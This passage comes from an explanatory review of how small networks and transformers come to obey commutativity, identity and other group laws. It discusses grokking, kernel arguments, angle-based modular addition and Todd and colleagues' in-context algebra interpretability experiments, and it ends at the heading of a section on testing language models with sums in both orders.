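One could object that a network whose design guarantees a+b = b+a does know the law, and knows it better than one that learned it from examples, since it always gives the same answer for both orders. People don't think less of a calculator because an engineer designed its circuits. Building in such laws is also useful because, as Abe and colleagues point out, training data are limited, and a design that reflects the structure of a problem usually does better on unseen data.

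A held-out test is meant to show what training produced. If a network would pass even after training on random answers, or with no training at all, its passing is no evidence of what training did. Someone who only needs consistent answers doesn't need to know whether the symmetry came from the designer or from training.

Knowing the law normally includes knowing when it applies, which built-in symmetry also doesn't provide. A network that adds shared embeddings treats 8−3 and 3−8 alike, just as it does 8+3 and 3+8. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* describes a construction in which the order of the numbers matters unless the operator is commutative.

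It is easier to tell what a network has learned when its designers report what they built in. Sadeghi and colleagues state that they fixed which digit positions are combined in multiplication, while the network learned to recognise digits and to carry. They also trained the same multiplication unit with embeddings that had only been trained to reproduce numbers. The unit then got between 29% and 44% of products right, compared with 99.98% when the embeddings and the arithmetic were trained together, so the built-in structure alone did not account for the higher accuracy.

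## When small networks begin to obey commutativity

If the designer has not built symmetry into a network, the network can acquire it only from training. How soon that happens depends partly on the form of the inputs. In a common set-up, each number becomes a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 in the place that belongs to that number. The lists for the first and second inputs then stand side by side. Modulo 5, three pairs look like this:

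| Sum | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1+3 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 3+1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1+4 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |

The inner product is a simple measure of similarity, which here counts the positions where both input vectors have a 1. It is 1 for 1+3 and 1+4, because they share a first input, but 0 for 1+3 and 3+1. By this measure, a mirror pair is no more similar to the original than a pair of two entirely different numbers.

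A learner that answers new questions by their similarity to old ones therefore gets no direct help with 3+1 from having seen 1+3. The pairs that resemble 3+1 are the others in its row and column, and they push the learner toward wrong answers because none of them equals 4.

### Learners with a fixed measure of similarity

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about kernel methods. These methods score a new input by adding up contributions from the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, is fixed before any data is used. A wide network behaves much like a kernel method early in training, while its parameters are still close to their starting values.

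The proof relies on renaming the symbols. Suppose we rename the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers, using a different code for each. Mohamadi and colleagues show that the renamed table is exactly as hard as the original for a two-layer network with one-hot inputs and random starting parameters to learn. They don't discuss mirror pairs, but their result has a consequence for them. After the renaming, 3+8 might become 40+17 and 8+3 might become 62+5, and nothing marks these as the same two numbers in reverse. A kernel that is unaffected by such renaming can depend only on whether two pairs share a first input and whether they share a second input. It therefore treats 8+3 as no more similar to 3+8 than 50+71 is.

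The theorem states that any kernel method of this type must train on at least some constant share of the table, however large the table is. With fewer training pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a method that gives every answer a score of 0. The theorem doesn't specify the share. It also covers only squared error, and a method with a large squared error can still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that a similar limit applies to accuracy but leave the question open.

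A random split usually puts some pairs into training in both orders, and a network might learn from these that order doesn't matter. Perin and Deny studied a comparable problem with rotated images of handwritten digits in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024). They trained networks on nine digits at every angle and on the tenth at every angle except upright. With eight angles, three common types of network did much worse on the missing upright images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, and no grokking occurred.

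Their explanation uses kernel methods, and it carries over to swaps. Take 1+3 and 3+1 modulo 5, whose answer is 4, and 2+4 and 4+2, whose answer is 1. Code the answer 4 as +1 and the answer 1 as −1, and train on every pair except 3+1. The training data show that 2 and 4 can change places without affecting the answer. But 3+1 shares neither input with any of the three training pairs, so the kernel gives all three the same similarity to it, k. If s is the similarity of a pair to itself, fitting the training answers exactly makes the three weights add up to −1/(s+2k). The predicted value for 3+1 is k times this total:

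−k/(s+2k)

With the inner product as the kernel, k and the prediction are both 0, which favours neither answer. With any positive k, the prediction is negative and therefore wrong, because two of the three equally similar examples have the other answer. Perin and Deny's general formula gives the same error, (s+3k)/(s+2k). It assumes that the examples of the two classes alternate at equal distances, which is exactly true of these four pairs but only roughly true of the digits. If the designer builds the swap into the network, the kernel no longer distinguishes 1+3 from 3+1, and the error is zero.

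Accuracy on the missing digit images improved as Perin and Deny added more angles, because the neighbouring images then looked more like the missing one. Swapping the numbers in a sum has no intermediate positions to add. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that the designer hasn't built in. That conclusion is too strong for arithmetic, since the picture classifiers of Liu, Zhang and colleagues carried answers over to reversed sums almost perfectly on large tables.

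The theory assumes a fixed kernel, but the kernel changes in networks that learn modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues measured it during training and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. They attribute grokking to this transition. When they made the starting parameters very small, the network had to change its kernel to fit the training pairs. The delay between training and test accuracy rising then shrank or disappeared, although both rose more slowly. They also prove that a network can generalise from a number of pairs that grows roughly as p^(5/3) if it fits those pairs by a wide margin while keeping every parameter small. The whole table grows as p², so the share the network needs falls as the table gets larger.

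The case is less clear for transformers, which normally use the same embeddings for both inputs. Mohamadi and colleagues note that their renaming result needs small modifications to cover this. The renaming must use the same code for both inputs, which preserves the relation between 3+8 and 8+3. A transformer can therefore treat mirror pairs as related from the start, though how closely probably depends on how strongly it responds to the position signal.

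### Agreement in Tan and Huang's transformer

Tan and Huang trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. Throughout training, they checked for each pair whether the network's highest-scoring answer to a+b was also its highest-scoring answer to b+a. They reasoned that commutativity is easier to learn than addition itself, so the network might be expected to learn it first. To their surprise, the answers did not agree on all the training pairs until the network grokked.

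A network that has only memorized its training answers still gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a) for about 31% of its training pairs. Out of every 100 training pairs, about 30 have their swapped pair in the training set too, and one has a = b, so swapping changes nothing. For the remaining 69 or so, the network has to guess the answer to the swapped pair, and on average fewer than one matches by chance. A rise in agreement to 31% while the network is fitting its training data therefore isn't evidence of commutativity.

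A network using order-blind lookup, by contrast, would have shown complete agreement as soon as it had fitted its training pairs. The delay means that this transformer did not store its answers that way, although its shared embeddings might have made it easy. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's small transformer got most reversed training pairs right long before it could answer pairs trained in neither order, so late agreement is evidently not general among transformers that learn modular addition. The two experiments used tables of different sizes, but it isn't clear whether that or some other difference in the set-up explains the different results.

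A network that gets every answer right must give the same answer in both orders, so agreement had to be complete by the end of grokking. Tan and Huang accordingly describe commutativity as a necessary condition. Another of their experiments illustrates that it is not sufficient. They added random noise to the number embeddings during training, with a standard deviation that started at 0.5 and fell to 0.4 once training accuracy had passed 20%. The network generalised sooner than without noise. It also gave the same answer in both orders for the training pairs right after it had fitted them, before it grokked and learned the whole table.

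Order-blind lookup would behave the same way. Tan and Huang mention that held-out accuracy rose in steps under this training. They attribute this to memorising first and generalising later, and leave the details to future work. A network that relied on order-blind lookup for a while would plateau at about 30% held-out accuracy. Scoring the reversed training pairs separately would show whether order-blind lookup accounts for one of the steps.

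Tan and Huang had tried noise because they suspected that grokking depends on robustness, meaning that small changes to the input have little effect on the output. They prove that a sufficiently robust network classifies a new input correctly if it lies close enough to a training input. The proof assumes that the two inputs have the same correct answer. This is reasonable for images of digits, but in modular addition two different pairs that share an input never have the same answer. If the inputs are one-hot vectors, the theorem also doesn't apply to any two different pairs, because they are at least √2 apart and it only covers distances of at most 1. The theorem therefore can't explain on its own why noise helped with addition.

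Their other explanation is that noise helps because it leads the network to learn commutativity early. To support this, they added a penalty to the loss equal to 100 times the squared difference between the network's scores for a+b and b+a on the training pairs. The penalty sped up generalisation more than the noise did.

The penalty is better evidence than the noise because it acts on commutativity directly. But it also in effect supplies the answers to reversed training pairs, which raises the share of the table with known answers from 30% to about 51%. Power and colleagues found that more training data by itself shortens the delay. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could drop the penalty and add the swapped pairs, with their answers, to the training data. If that network generalised just as soon, the extra answers would be enough to explain the gain.

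Tan and Huang also compared the full set of scores for the two orders. In ordinary training, the distance between them fell to zero and stayed there. In training with noise, the distance became erratic after held-out accuracy reached 100%, even though the chosen answers still agreed. They conclude that the two networks represent the sums differently. Some of the fluctuation may be harmless, because these were raw scores rather than probabilities.

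### Adding by angles

Once a network has grokked modular addition, its commutativity usually follows from how it adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a trained transformer represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, which gives the same result in either order. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found the same method in networks of a simpler design.

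Modulo 5, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, the network places 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. They total 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, and 144° is the angle for 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines them in accordance with two standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

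Here w is 2πk/p, and the whole number k determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p−1 go round the circle. The network then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. For 3+4 modulo 5 with k equal to 1, the cosine is 1 for the answer 2, 0.31 for 1 and 3, and −0.81 for 0 and 4.

On a larger table, one circle doesn't separate the answers well. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. Networks therefore use several values of k at once, each giving a different circle. A wrong answer that scores almost as well as the right one on one circle scores much lower on another, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

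Swapping a and b leaves both identities unchanged. Anything a network computes from a+b alone is commutative and obeys the shift law. A network that adds by angles therefore doesn't need to learn either law as a separate fact. It also doesn't need shared embeddings. Sager and colleagues used side-by-side one-hot vectors, so their networks had to learn the angles for the first and second inputs separately.

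Some networks use a related method that Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Such a network averages the two points on the circle and works from the midpoint. The average of the two cosines is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

and the sines follow the same pattern. The second factor depends on the sum. The first depends on the difference, but swapping the inputs only changes the sign of a−b, which doesn't affect its cosine. This method is therefore commutative too.

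This method, however, does not treat all pairs with the same sum alike. If a and b lie almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and that circle contributes very little to the scores. The pairs 1+3 and 2+2 may therefore get the same answer with quite different scores. An experimenter could distinguish this method from the addition of angles by comparing the scores under the shift law, but not by testing commutativity.

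### Early internal changes and late agreement

The computation behind grokking grows gradually, even though accuracy makes the change look sudden. Nanda and colleagues identified the few frequencies, or values of k, that the finished network relied on. They then removed those frequencies from the network's output at earlier stages of training and measured how much worse it did on its training pairs. The damage grew while performance on held-out pairs was still poor, so the network was already using the angles to some extent.

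This can be compatible with Tan and Huang's result, though it looks inconsistent. A network that is already computing something symmetric can still give different answers to 3+8 and 8+3, because the score for each answer can combine a memorised part with a part that comes from the rule, and an agreement test compares only the top answers. In the following invented example, 3+8 was in training and 8+3 was not.

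| Stage | Sum | Score for 11 | Score for 50 | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3+8 | 10 memorised + 2 from the rule | 0 | 11 |
| Early | 8+3 | 2 from the rule | 4 from other memorised sums | 50 |
| Later | 3+8 | 10 memorised + 5 from the rule | 0 | 11 |
| Later | 8+3 | 5 from the rule | 4 from other memorised sums | 11 |

The rule contributes equally to both orders at each stage. Agreement changes only when that contribution exceeds 4. If this happens for many pairs at about the same time, agreement and held-out accuracy rise together. This account would make the two findings compatible, but neither experiment tested it.

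Comparing all the scores for the two orders wouldn't reveal the rule any earlier. The rule makes the same contribution to both sets of scores, so subtracting one set from the other cancels it and leaves only the memorised part. The distance that Tan and Huang plotted would therefore show memorised answers fading, but not the rule growing. The rank of the right answer on pairs trained in neither order is a better early sign of the rule.

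Some independent evidence suggests that the two parts can coexist. Sager and colleagues cite work by Merrill and co-authors in which a small part of a network generalised while a larger part memorised. In their own experiments, Sager and colleagues fitted a purely trigonometric function to the outputs of two kinds of grokked network. The fitted function alone got every held-out pair right, but one kind of network averaged only 97.6% on those pairs, so its errors must have come from something else in the network.

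### The same method in more or fewer neurons

Those two kinds of network also show how much networks with the same symmetry can differ. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 60% of the table for addition modulo 31. They kept the task and the network the same but varied the learning rule, their term for the method of computing and applying parameter updates. With some learning rules, the network fitted its training pairs but never generalised. Whenever grokking occurred on this task, the network had learned to add by angles.

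With standard training, the neurons in the first hidden layer received learning signals of very different sizes, and about 154 of the 256 were effectively in use at the end, judging by the strength of each neuron's connections to the next layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron a signal of equal size, the number rose to about 254. Average held-out accuracy was 99.8% with standard training and 97.6% with equal signals.

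A commutativity test on these networks would be easy to misread. If errors in the two orders are independent, the first network should get exactly one order right on about 0.4% of the pairs held out in both orders, and the second on about 4.7%. Both networks add by the same symmetric method, but the second would violate commutativity nearly 12 times as often because it is less accurate.

Passing the test would also not reveal differences between networks that matter for other purposes. When Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random, the networks that spread the computation over nearly all their neurons kept more of their accuracy. The networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle.

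The standard networks reached their concentrated form during the delay before generalisation. Nearly all the neurons took part when the networks first fitted their training pairs. By the time held-out accuracy reached 95%, the effective share of neurons taking part had dropped to between 59% and 67%, and it changed little after that. This is another sign that the networks reorganise internally before accuracy settles. But concentration doesn't show that a network has learned the rule, because the networks with equalised signals generalised while hardly concentrating at all.

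### Commutativity without addition

The networks discussed so far learned commutativity either along with the rule or somewhat before it. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* describes a network that learned an operation whose only rule was that order doesn't matter. The researchers took GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and reset its parameters to random values so that it knew nothing about arithmetic. They trained it on expressions with six numbers, such as 6+3+5+3+5+2 modulo 7, and gave each number its own symbol.

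The commutativity test used a mirrored split on a larger scale. For every test expression, the training data contained the same six numbers in another order, with the answer. Other expressions appeared in many orders during training, which gave the network evidence that order didn't matter.

A network could pass by adding the numbers, so the researchers introduced a second operation, ⊕. For each collection of numbers, they picked a random answer and used it for every order. They also made 0 an identity element, so inserting it into an expression left the answer unchanged. This is the random but symmetric control, extended to six inputs. Three other operations depended on order, including one that returns the first number and one that returns the last. A network that discarded all information about position would have failed on those.

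The operations that return the first or last number were the easiest to learn. For both "+" and ⊕, the network handled inserted zeros almost perfectly with about 1,000 training examples of that type. Reordered expressions were the hardest, and the network needed between 10,000 and 20,000 examples per symbol to pass 99% accuracy on them. With 3,000 examples modulo 7, the network got every training expression right but did not do well on new orderings.

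The design of the tests probably explains the gap between the two laws. When the researchers tested an expression with an inserted 0, the training data included the same expression without the 0 and with the other numbers in the same order, so the network only had to skip one symbol. To use commutativity, it had to recognise the same six numbers in any of up to 720 orders. A sum of two numbers has only two possible orders, so the result doesn't show that commutativity is harder than the identity law on an ordinary operation table.

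*Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* points out that there are far fewer training examples than possible expressions. Modulo 7, there are 46,656 expressions without zeros, since each of the six places can hold any of six numbers, and 10,000 to 20,000 examples would cover 21% to 43% of them. A list that ignored order would need only 462 entries, one for each different collection of numbers. The gap between examples and expressions is much larger modulo 13, which the study also tested. The same training set would cover less than 1% of nearly three million expressions, though a list that ignored order would still need only 12,376 entries.

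The network did no better on "+" than on ⊕. The researchers take this to show that it relied on the two laws and did not calculate. That seems right, but then the experiment gives no evidence of addition. Because the answers to ⊕ are random, a network can only solve reordered expressions by order-blind lookup, matching the numbers to a collection seen in training and retrieving its answer. The same lookup is enough to explain equal success on "+". To test for addition, the researchers would have had to withhold some collections of numbers in every order, as a paired split does.

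The experiment shows that a network can learn from data when to ignore order. GPT-2 also scored above 99% on the operations where order matters, so it must have used the symbol between the numbers to decide how to treat them. The network's internal values support this conclusion. As the training set grew, the values for different orders of a "+" expression became more alike than those for different orders of the same numbers under an order-sensitive operation.

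## Telling the laws apart when symbols change their meaning

In the experiments so far, each symbol kept its meaning throughout training, so a network could memorize answers for each symbol or learn the symbol's place on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) prevented both in *In-Context Algebra* by changing what the symbols meant in every new sequence of facts. They tested the laws one at a time and looked inside the network to see how it produced its answers.

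### Letters without a fixed meaning

Each sequence lists products from one or more finite groups, written in letters. (A product here is the result of combining two elements, even if the operation is addition.) The network has to supply the last answer, which makes the final, incomplete fact the query. Here is a short invented sequence for addition modulo 5:

kb=m, dr=r, mr=b, bk=

If d, k, b, m and r stand for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the facts are 1+2=3, 0+4=4 and 3+4=2. The query is 2+1, so the missing answer is m. The network sees only the letters, and in the next sequence they may mean something else:

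| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | d | k | b | m | r |
| Second sequence | b | r | m | d | k |

In the second sequence, kb means 4+0, so its answer is k. The 16 letters can be assigned to five numbers in 524,160 ways and to ten numbers in about 29 billion. The answer to kb= in one sequence therefore doesn't help in the next, and the network can only use the facts it has seen in the current sequence. It also can't add by angles, as networks with fixed symbols do, unless it first works out from those facts where each letter belongs on the circle.

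Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts. The facts came from modular addition with 3 to 10 elements and from three dihedral groups, which consist of the turns and flips that leave a triangle, a square or a pentagon looking the same. Dihedral groups are not commutative. For example, if a triangle has one corner at the top, turning it clockwise by a third of a full turn and then flipping it left to right moves that corner to the left, but flipping it first moves the corner to the right. A sequence could mix several groups, each with its own letters.

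### Several ways to reach one answer

Both kinds of lookup are still possible in this task, but the network now has to look up the answer in the sequence. If dm=m appeared earlier, the network can answer dm= by copying. If dr=r also appeared, it can instead work out that d is the identity, which gives the same correct answer, m.

Copying is often possible because the tables are small. A group of ten elements has only 100 products, so a long sequence repeats many of them. Todd and colleagues found that a network could answer about 90% of queries by copying after 200 facts, and 45% after 50. High accuracy on ordinary sequences would therefore be weak evidence that the network has learned the laws.

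They also tested the network on sequences from which they had removed both the query and its mirror. This is a paired split within a single sequence, so neither kind of lookup can do better than guessing. With enough facts, the network was still almost always right. A network that knows which letters belong together has only three to ten to choose from, rather than 16, but guessing among them would still be right far less often.

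This rules out lookup but doesn't show which law the network uses instead. Todd and colleagues therefore built five sets of test sequences, each containing the facts needed for one strategy. The examples use the letters of the first sequence above.

| Set | Facts the sequence must contain | Facts removed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The query with its answer | None | kb=m gives kb=m |
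| Mirrored copying | The mirror of the query | The query | kb=m gives bk=m |
| Identity | A fact that reveals the identity, which is also in the query | The query and its mirror | dr=r gives dm=m |
| Associativity | Three facts that combine to give the answer | The query and its mirror | kk=b, kb=m and bb=r give km=r |
| Cancellation | All other facts with the same first letter or the same second letter as the query | The query and its mirror | kd=k, kb=m, mk=r and rk=d are among the facts that give kk=b |

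In the associativity example, m equals kb, so the query km is k(kb). This equals (kk)b, which is bb, and the sequence gives bb=r.

Cancellation rules out every answer already used in the query's row or column, since a group's table never repeats an answer there. For kk, the facts rule out k, m, r and d, which leaves only b.

The network's accuracy on each set depended on the length of the sequence:

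| Set | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored copying | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |

At its best, the network scored 97% or more on every set except associativity. The scores at 50 and 100 facts come from 400 sequences each, so the two associativity scores could differ by chance, but the fall to 40% at 200 facts is too large to be due to chance.

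Oddly, both kinds of query get harder as the number of facts grows, perhaps because of the training data. A group of three elements has only nine products, so once a sequence contains a few dozen facts from it, the query or its mirror is almost certainly among them. The network would then have had little practice answering late queries about small groups by other means. Consistent with this, its held-out accuracy on the three-element group began to fall after 25 facts.

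Even the 60% may overstate how well the network uses associativity. With the query and its mirror removed, the remaining facts can still rule out most of the wrong letters, so the network could get some of these queries right by eliminating those letters and guessing among the rest.

### How many queries each law can answer

A network may do well on identity queries and still rely on identity for only a few of its answers. To see how many queries each strategy could answer, Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each one and tested the programs on 2,000 ordinary sequences and 2,000 with the query and its mirror removed. The programs ran in a fixed order, and each received only the queries that the earlier ones couldn't answer. The percentages are averages over sequences of different lengths.

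| Strategy, in the order applied | Ordinary sequences | Query and mirror removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 67.9% | not possible |
| Mirrored copying | 12.1% | not possible |
| Identity | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All strategies together | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Network's accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Identity covers many of the queries in the last column because a large share of the products in a small table involve the identity. A network that applied only the identity law would get at least 28.7% of these queries right, so 28.7% is a better baseline than guessing. The shares also depend on the order of the programs. If cancellation had come before identity, some of the queries counted under identity would have counted under cancellation.

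These figures show which queries a strategy could answer, but not which strategy the network used. Identity and cancellation together cover 67.8% of the queries, so they can't account for all of the 87.3% that the network got right. Even if it made no mistakes on the queries they cover, it must have answered about 60% of the others correctly.

Associativity and incomplete elimination are both possible sources of these extra answers. The cancellation program counts a query only if exactly one letter is left, but when two are left, a network that picks one of them at random will still be right half the time.

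### One component copies in both orders

To find out which strategies the network used, Todd and colleagues changed parts of its computation and watched the effect on its answers. They began with its 32 attention heads. An attention head gives a weight to each earlier symbol in the sequence and passes on information mainly from those with the most weight.

They recorded a head's output on a sequence where copying was possible, then inserted that output while the network processed a sequence where copying was impossible. If the head does the copying, the first sequence's answer should become more probable in the second. One head in the last layer raised this probability by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head was the only one with a strong effect on mirrored copying, where it raised the probability by 0.48.

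This head gives most of its weight to the answer of the matching fact and raises that letter's score. It uses the exact fact if the sequence contains it, and the mirror if only the mirror is there. When Todd and colleagues added a second copy of a fact with a wrong answer, the head raised the scores of both answers.

The results on dihedral groups show that the head copies the mirrored answer even when order matters and that answer is wrong. On mirrored queries from modular addition, the letter whose score the head raised most was the right answer 97% of the time. On mirrored queries from dihedral groups, that letter was right only 32.5% of the time, but the head still promoted the letter with the most weight 97% of the time.

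Indiscriminate copying would produce roughly the same result as the 32.5% observed. Swapping two different elements leaves the product unchanged for 40% of pairs in the triangle's symmetry group, 57% in the square's and 33% in the pentagon's.

The whole network did much better than this head. With enough facts, it was nearly perfect on held-out dihedral queries, and Todd and colleagues explain that its other mechanisms refine the prediction where copying can't solve the problem. But if they had used only modular addition, the head's behaviour would have looked just like knowledge of commutativity. A network can pass a test on swapped pairs by copying, and a non-commutative group helps detect this because swapping the elements can change the answer.

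Subtraction can serve the same purpose with fixed symbols, but it isn't associative, and 0 leaves a number unchanged only when it comes second. A dihedral group satisfies all the group laws but isn't commutative, so a drop in performance is easier to interpret. The network also can't use the number of letters to tell the two kinds of group apart, since the triangle's group and addition modulo 6 both have six elements. It must infer from the facts that order matters, for instance by seeing both kb=m and bk=r.

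An experimenter who can't look inside a network could use the same contrast. The test sequence would come from a dihedral group and contain the mirror of the query, and the two orders would have different answers. A network that copies regardless of the group would repeat the mirrored answer, but one that uses the other facts correctly would not.

### How the network handles the identity

The network answers identity queries using two mechanisms in the last layer. For the query dm=, where d is the identity, one head raises the scores of both d and m. The copying head then lowers the score of d, because it gives weight to earlier facts in which d left another letter unchanged. That leaves m with the highest score.

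Neither mechanism is enough on its own. A network that only raises the probability of both letters in an identity query picks the right one about 50% of the time. A score of 50% on a test of the identity law can therefore mean that the network repeats one of the inputs without detecting which is the identity.

Todd and colleagues found that the network's internal values just before its answer fell into two clusters, one for queries that contain the identity and one for all others. The clusters did not depend on the letters or the group. To test whether this difference affects the answers, they shifted the values towards the identity cluster in 5,000 sequences whose queries did not contain the identity. The network then answered with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, and gave both letters nearly equal scores.

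Next they added a false fact that made one of the query letters look like the identity. The network then answered with the other letter in 96.1% of cases when the false fact was about the first letter, and in 79.6% when it was about the second. A false fact could also mislead the network when its values were not shifted, but shifting them away from the identity cluster restored the right answer 97% of the time. Together these results are strong evidence that the network uses both mechanisms, which its accuracy on identity queries could not have shown.

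This is close to the shortcut of copying the other input whenever one input is 0. But a network with fixed symbols only has to learn once which symbol is 0, while this one has to work out which symbol is the identity in every sequence. Kvinge and colleagues found little sign that their fixed-symbol networks handled the identity separately.

### Elimination

For cancellation, the network tracks two sets of letters. The first contains the candidate answers, which are the letters that have appeared in facts with either query letter. The second contains the answers already used in the query's row or column. The network raises the scores of the candidates and lowers the scores of the used answers.

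Several attention heads contribute to this. One puts an average of 74.4% of its attention weight on the answers of facts with the same first letter as the query. Another puts 57.1% on the answers of facts with the same second letter. Both heads lower the scores of the answer letters they attend to.

Todd and colleagues also located the part of the last layer's output that carries the candidates, and moved it from one sequence to another. In 99.8% of cases, the network then gave the answer expected from combining the first sequence's candidates with the second sequence's eliminations. They found a separate part for the eliminated letters that worked about equally well on queries without the identity, but its success levelled off at about 75% when they included identity queries. The network evidently answers identity queries differently, even though elimination could solve many of them too.

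Here every sequence uses a new table, and the network has to fill gaps in all of them, so it helps to learn a general method for eliminating answers. Training on a single fixed table doesn't teach a network to do this.

### The order in which the skills appear

The network learned these skills in an order that Todd and colleagues also found in other training runs and with other network sizes. It first learned where the equals signs and commas go. Next it learned which letters belong to the same group and began to raise the scores of both query letters. It then learned exact copying, followed by mirrored copying. After that, identity and cancellation improved together and more gradually, and associativity came last.

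Todd and colleagues suggest that identity and cancellation develop together because both depend on lowering the scores of wrong letters. How often each kind of query appears may also matter. In ordinary training sequences, exact copying answers by far the most queries, followed by mirrored copying. But frequency doesn't explain why associativity comes last, since associativity covers slightly more of those queries than cancellation does, even though the cancellation program ran first.

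Whether mirrored copying or identity comes first probably depends on the task. Inserted zeros were easier for GPT-2 than reordered numbers, but it had to match six numbers in any order, whereas this network needs to find only one reversed fact.

Networks trained on sequences with a single group were the slowest to learn to answer held-out queries. Those trained on more mixed sequences learned sooner and tended to end up more accurate. A single group fills the sequence with repeated facts, so the network can answer more of the queries by copying. Todd and colleagues think this may partly explain the difference.

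### Tables of an unfamiliar kind

If the strategies depend only on relations between letters, they should work for groups that never occurred in training. The training data included two of the five groups of eight elements, and the network's held-out accuracy was about as high on the other three as on those two.

Todd and colleagues also tested tables that don't obey all the group laws. A quasigroup has no repeats in any row or column, but it need not be associative or have an identity. On held-out queries from quasigroups, the network reached at most 50% accuracy, even with 200 facts. On queries that elimination alone could settle, accuracy rose to as much as 100% at around 50 facts. The network can therefore use elimination outside groups, at least in tables with no repeats in any row or column.

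The network got almost no held-out queries right on magmas, which are tables that need not obey any law. A random magma is in effect the control table with random answers, so these errors aren't a failure to apply a law.

The network did surprisingly well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity or inverses. This is hard to reconcile with its weak results on associativity, though Todd and colleagues' choice of semigroups may explain it. For example, if a semigroup's operation always returns the first input, a network could learn that pattern without regrouping anything.

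### Do separate strategies amount to knowing the algebra?

There is a good case that these strategies count as knowing algebra. They work for any letters and carry over to new groups, and three of them, all except mirrored copying, follow from laws that hold in every group. Todd and colleagues compare the network to school students who solve equations by manipulating letters without constantly thinking about the numbers behind them. We wouldn't deny that such a student knows algebra just because the rules can be listed separately.

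The weakness in associativity counts against this. Without associativity, the other laws can leave many possible tables. For seven elements, 6,240 tables are commutative, have a given identity and repeat no answer in any row or column, but only 120 of them are groups. A network using only copying, identity and elimination can't tell these 120 from the rest.

The missing law matters mainly when facts are scarce, because elimination fills the remaining gaps when the network is given most of the table. The pentagon's group has 100 products, and 20 of them determine the other 80 by associativity: each of the 10 elements followed by a one-fifth turn, and each followed by one particular flip. The network needed about 200 facts to become nearly perfect on this group. If all 200 are drawn at random from the group's table, they cover about 87 of the 100 products.

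That comparison is a little unfair, because random facts are less informative than chosen ones. Even so, a network that could use associativity fully should not need to see most of the table. Todd and colleagues also report that the part of the network's accuracy their programs could not explain came mainly from sequences with fewer facts, so the network may have other methods for such sequences that the researchers did not identify.

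Overall accuracy would not have revealed the weakness, because two networks can be equally accurate overall and still differ widely in how well they handle one of the laws. When Todd and colleagues varied the number of layers, networks with four and eight layers both scored 99.4% on held-out queries. On associativity queries, the four-layer network scored 85.9% and the eight-layer network scored 51.6%.

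These networks seem to have learned several consequences of the group laws that they can apply to unfamiliar symbols, but that isn't enough to say they have learned what a group is.

### Related work in 2026

Two later studies support the idea that transformers can use a symbol's role instead of its identity, though neither tests algebraic laws. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained transformers on patterns such as ABA and ABB. The transformers were given one example made of arbitrary symbols and had to complete another with the same pattern. They learned attention heads that represent the pattern independently of the symbols, and a further step that uses the pattern to select the right symbol.

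*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined a comparable mechanism in pretrained language models. The mechanism was functional well before the models reached high accuracy, and further examples strengthened it. If the same is true of algebra, a language model that fails a test of a law after seeing a few facts could already contain a mechanism that would let it pass after seeing more.

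Researchers can also use invented groups to test language models directly, because the groups' tables do not occur in the training text. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tests models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families this way. Each problem chains two to five operations, and the paper compares a model's direct answer to the whole problem with its answers to the separate steps. A model that gets every step right but the whole problem wrong can apply the operation to two elements but has trouble carrying the result forward. A network also has to carry results forward to use associativity.

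## Asking language models for A+B and B+A

In the experiments on small networks, the researchers chose which sums went into training. With a language model, an experimenter usually can't be certain that any short sum was held out, so they instead use sums of long random numbers, which almost certainly never appeared in the training text in either order.

When the numbers are long, neither A+B nor B+A appears in the model's training data, as in a paired split. Comparing the two answers then tests whether the model's method works equally well in both orders, rather than whether an answer carries over from a trained order to an untrained one. If the model gets one order wrong, the reason can't be that it stored the whole sum only in the other order.

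### 100,000 sums in both orders

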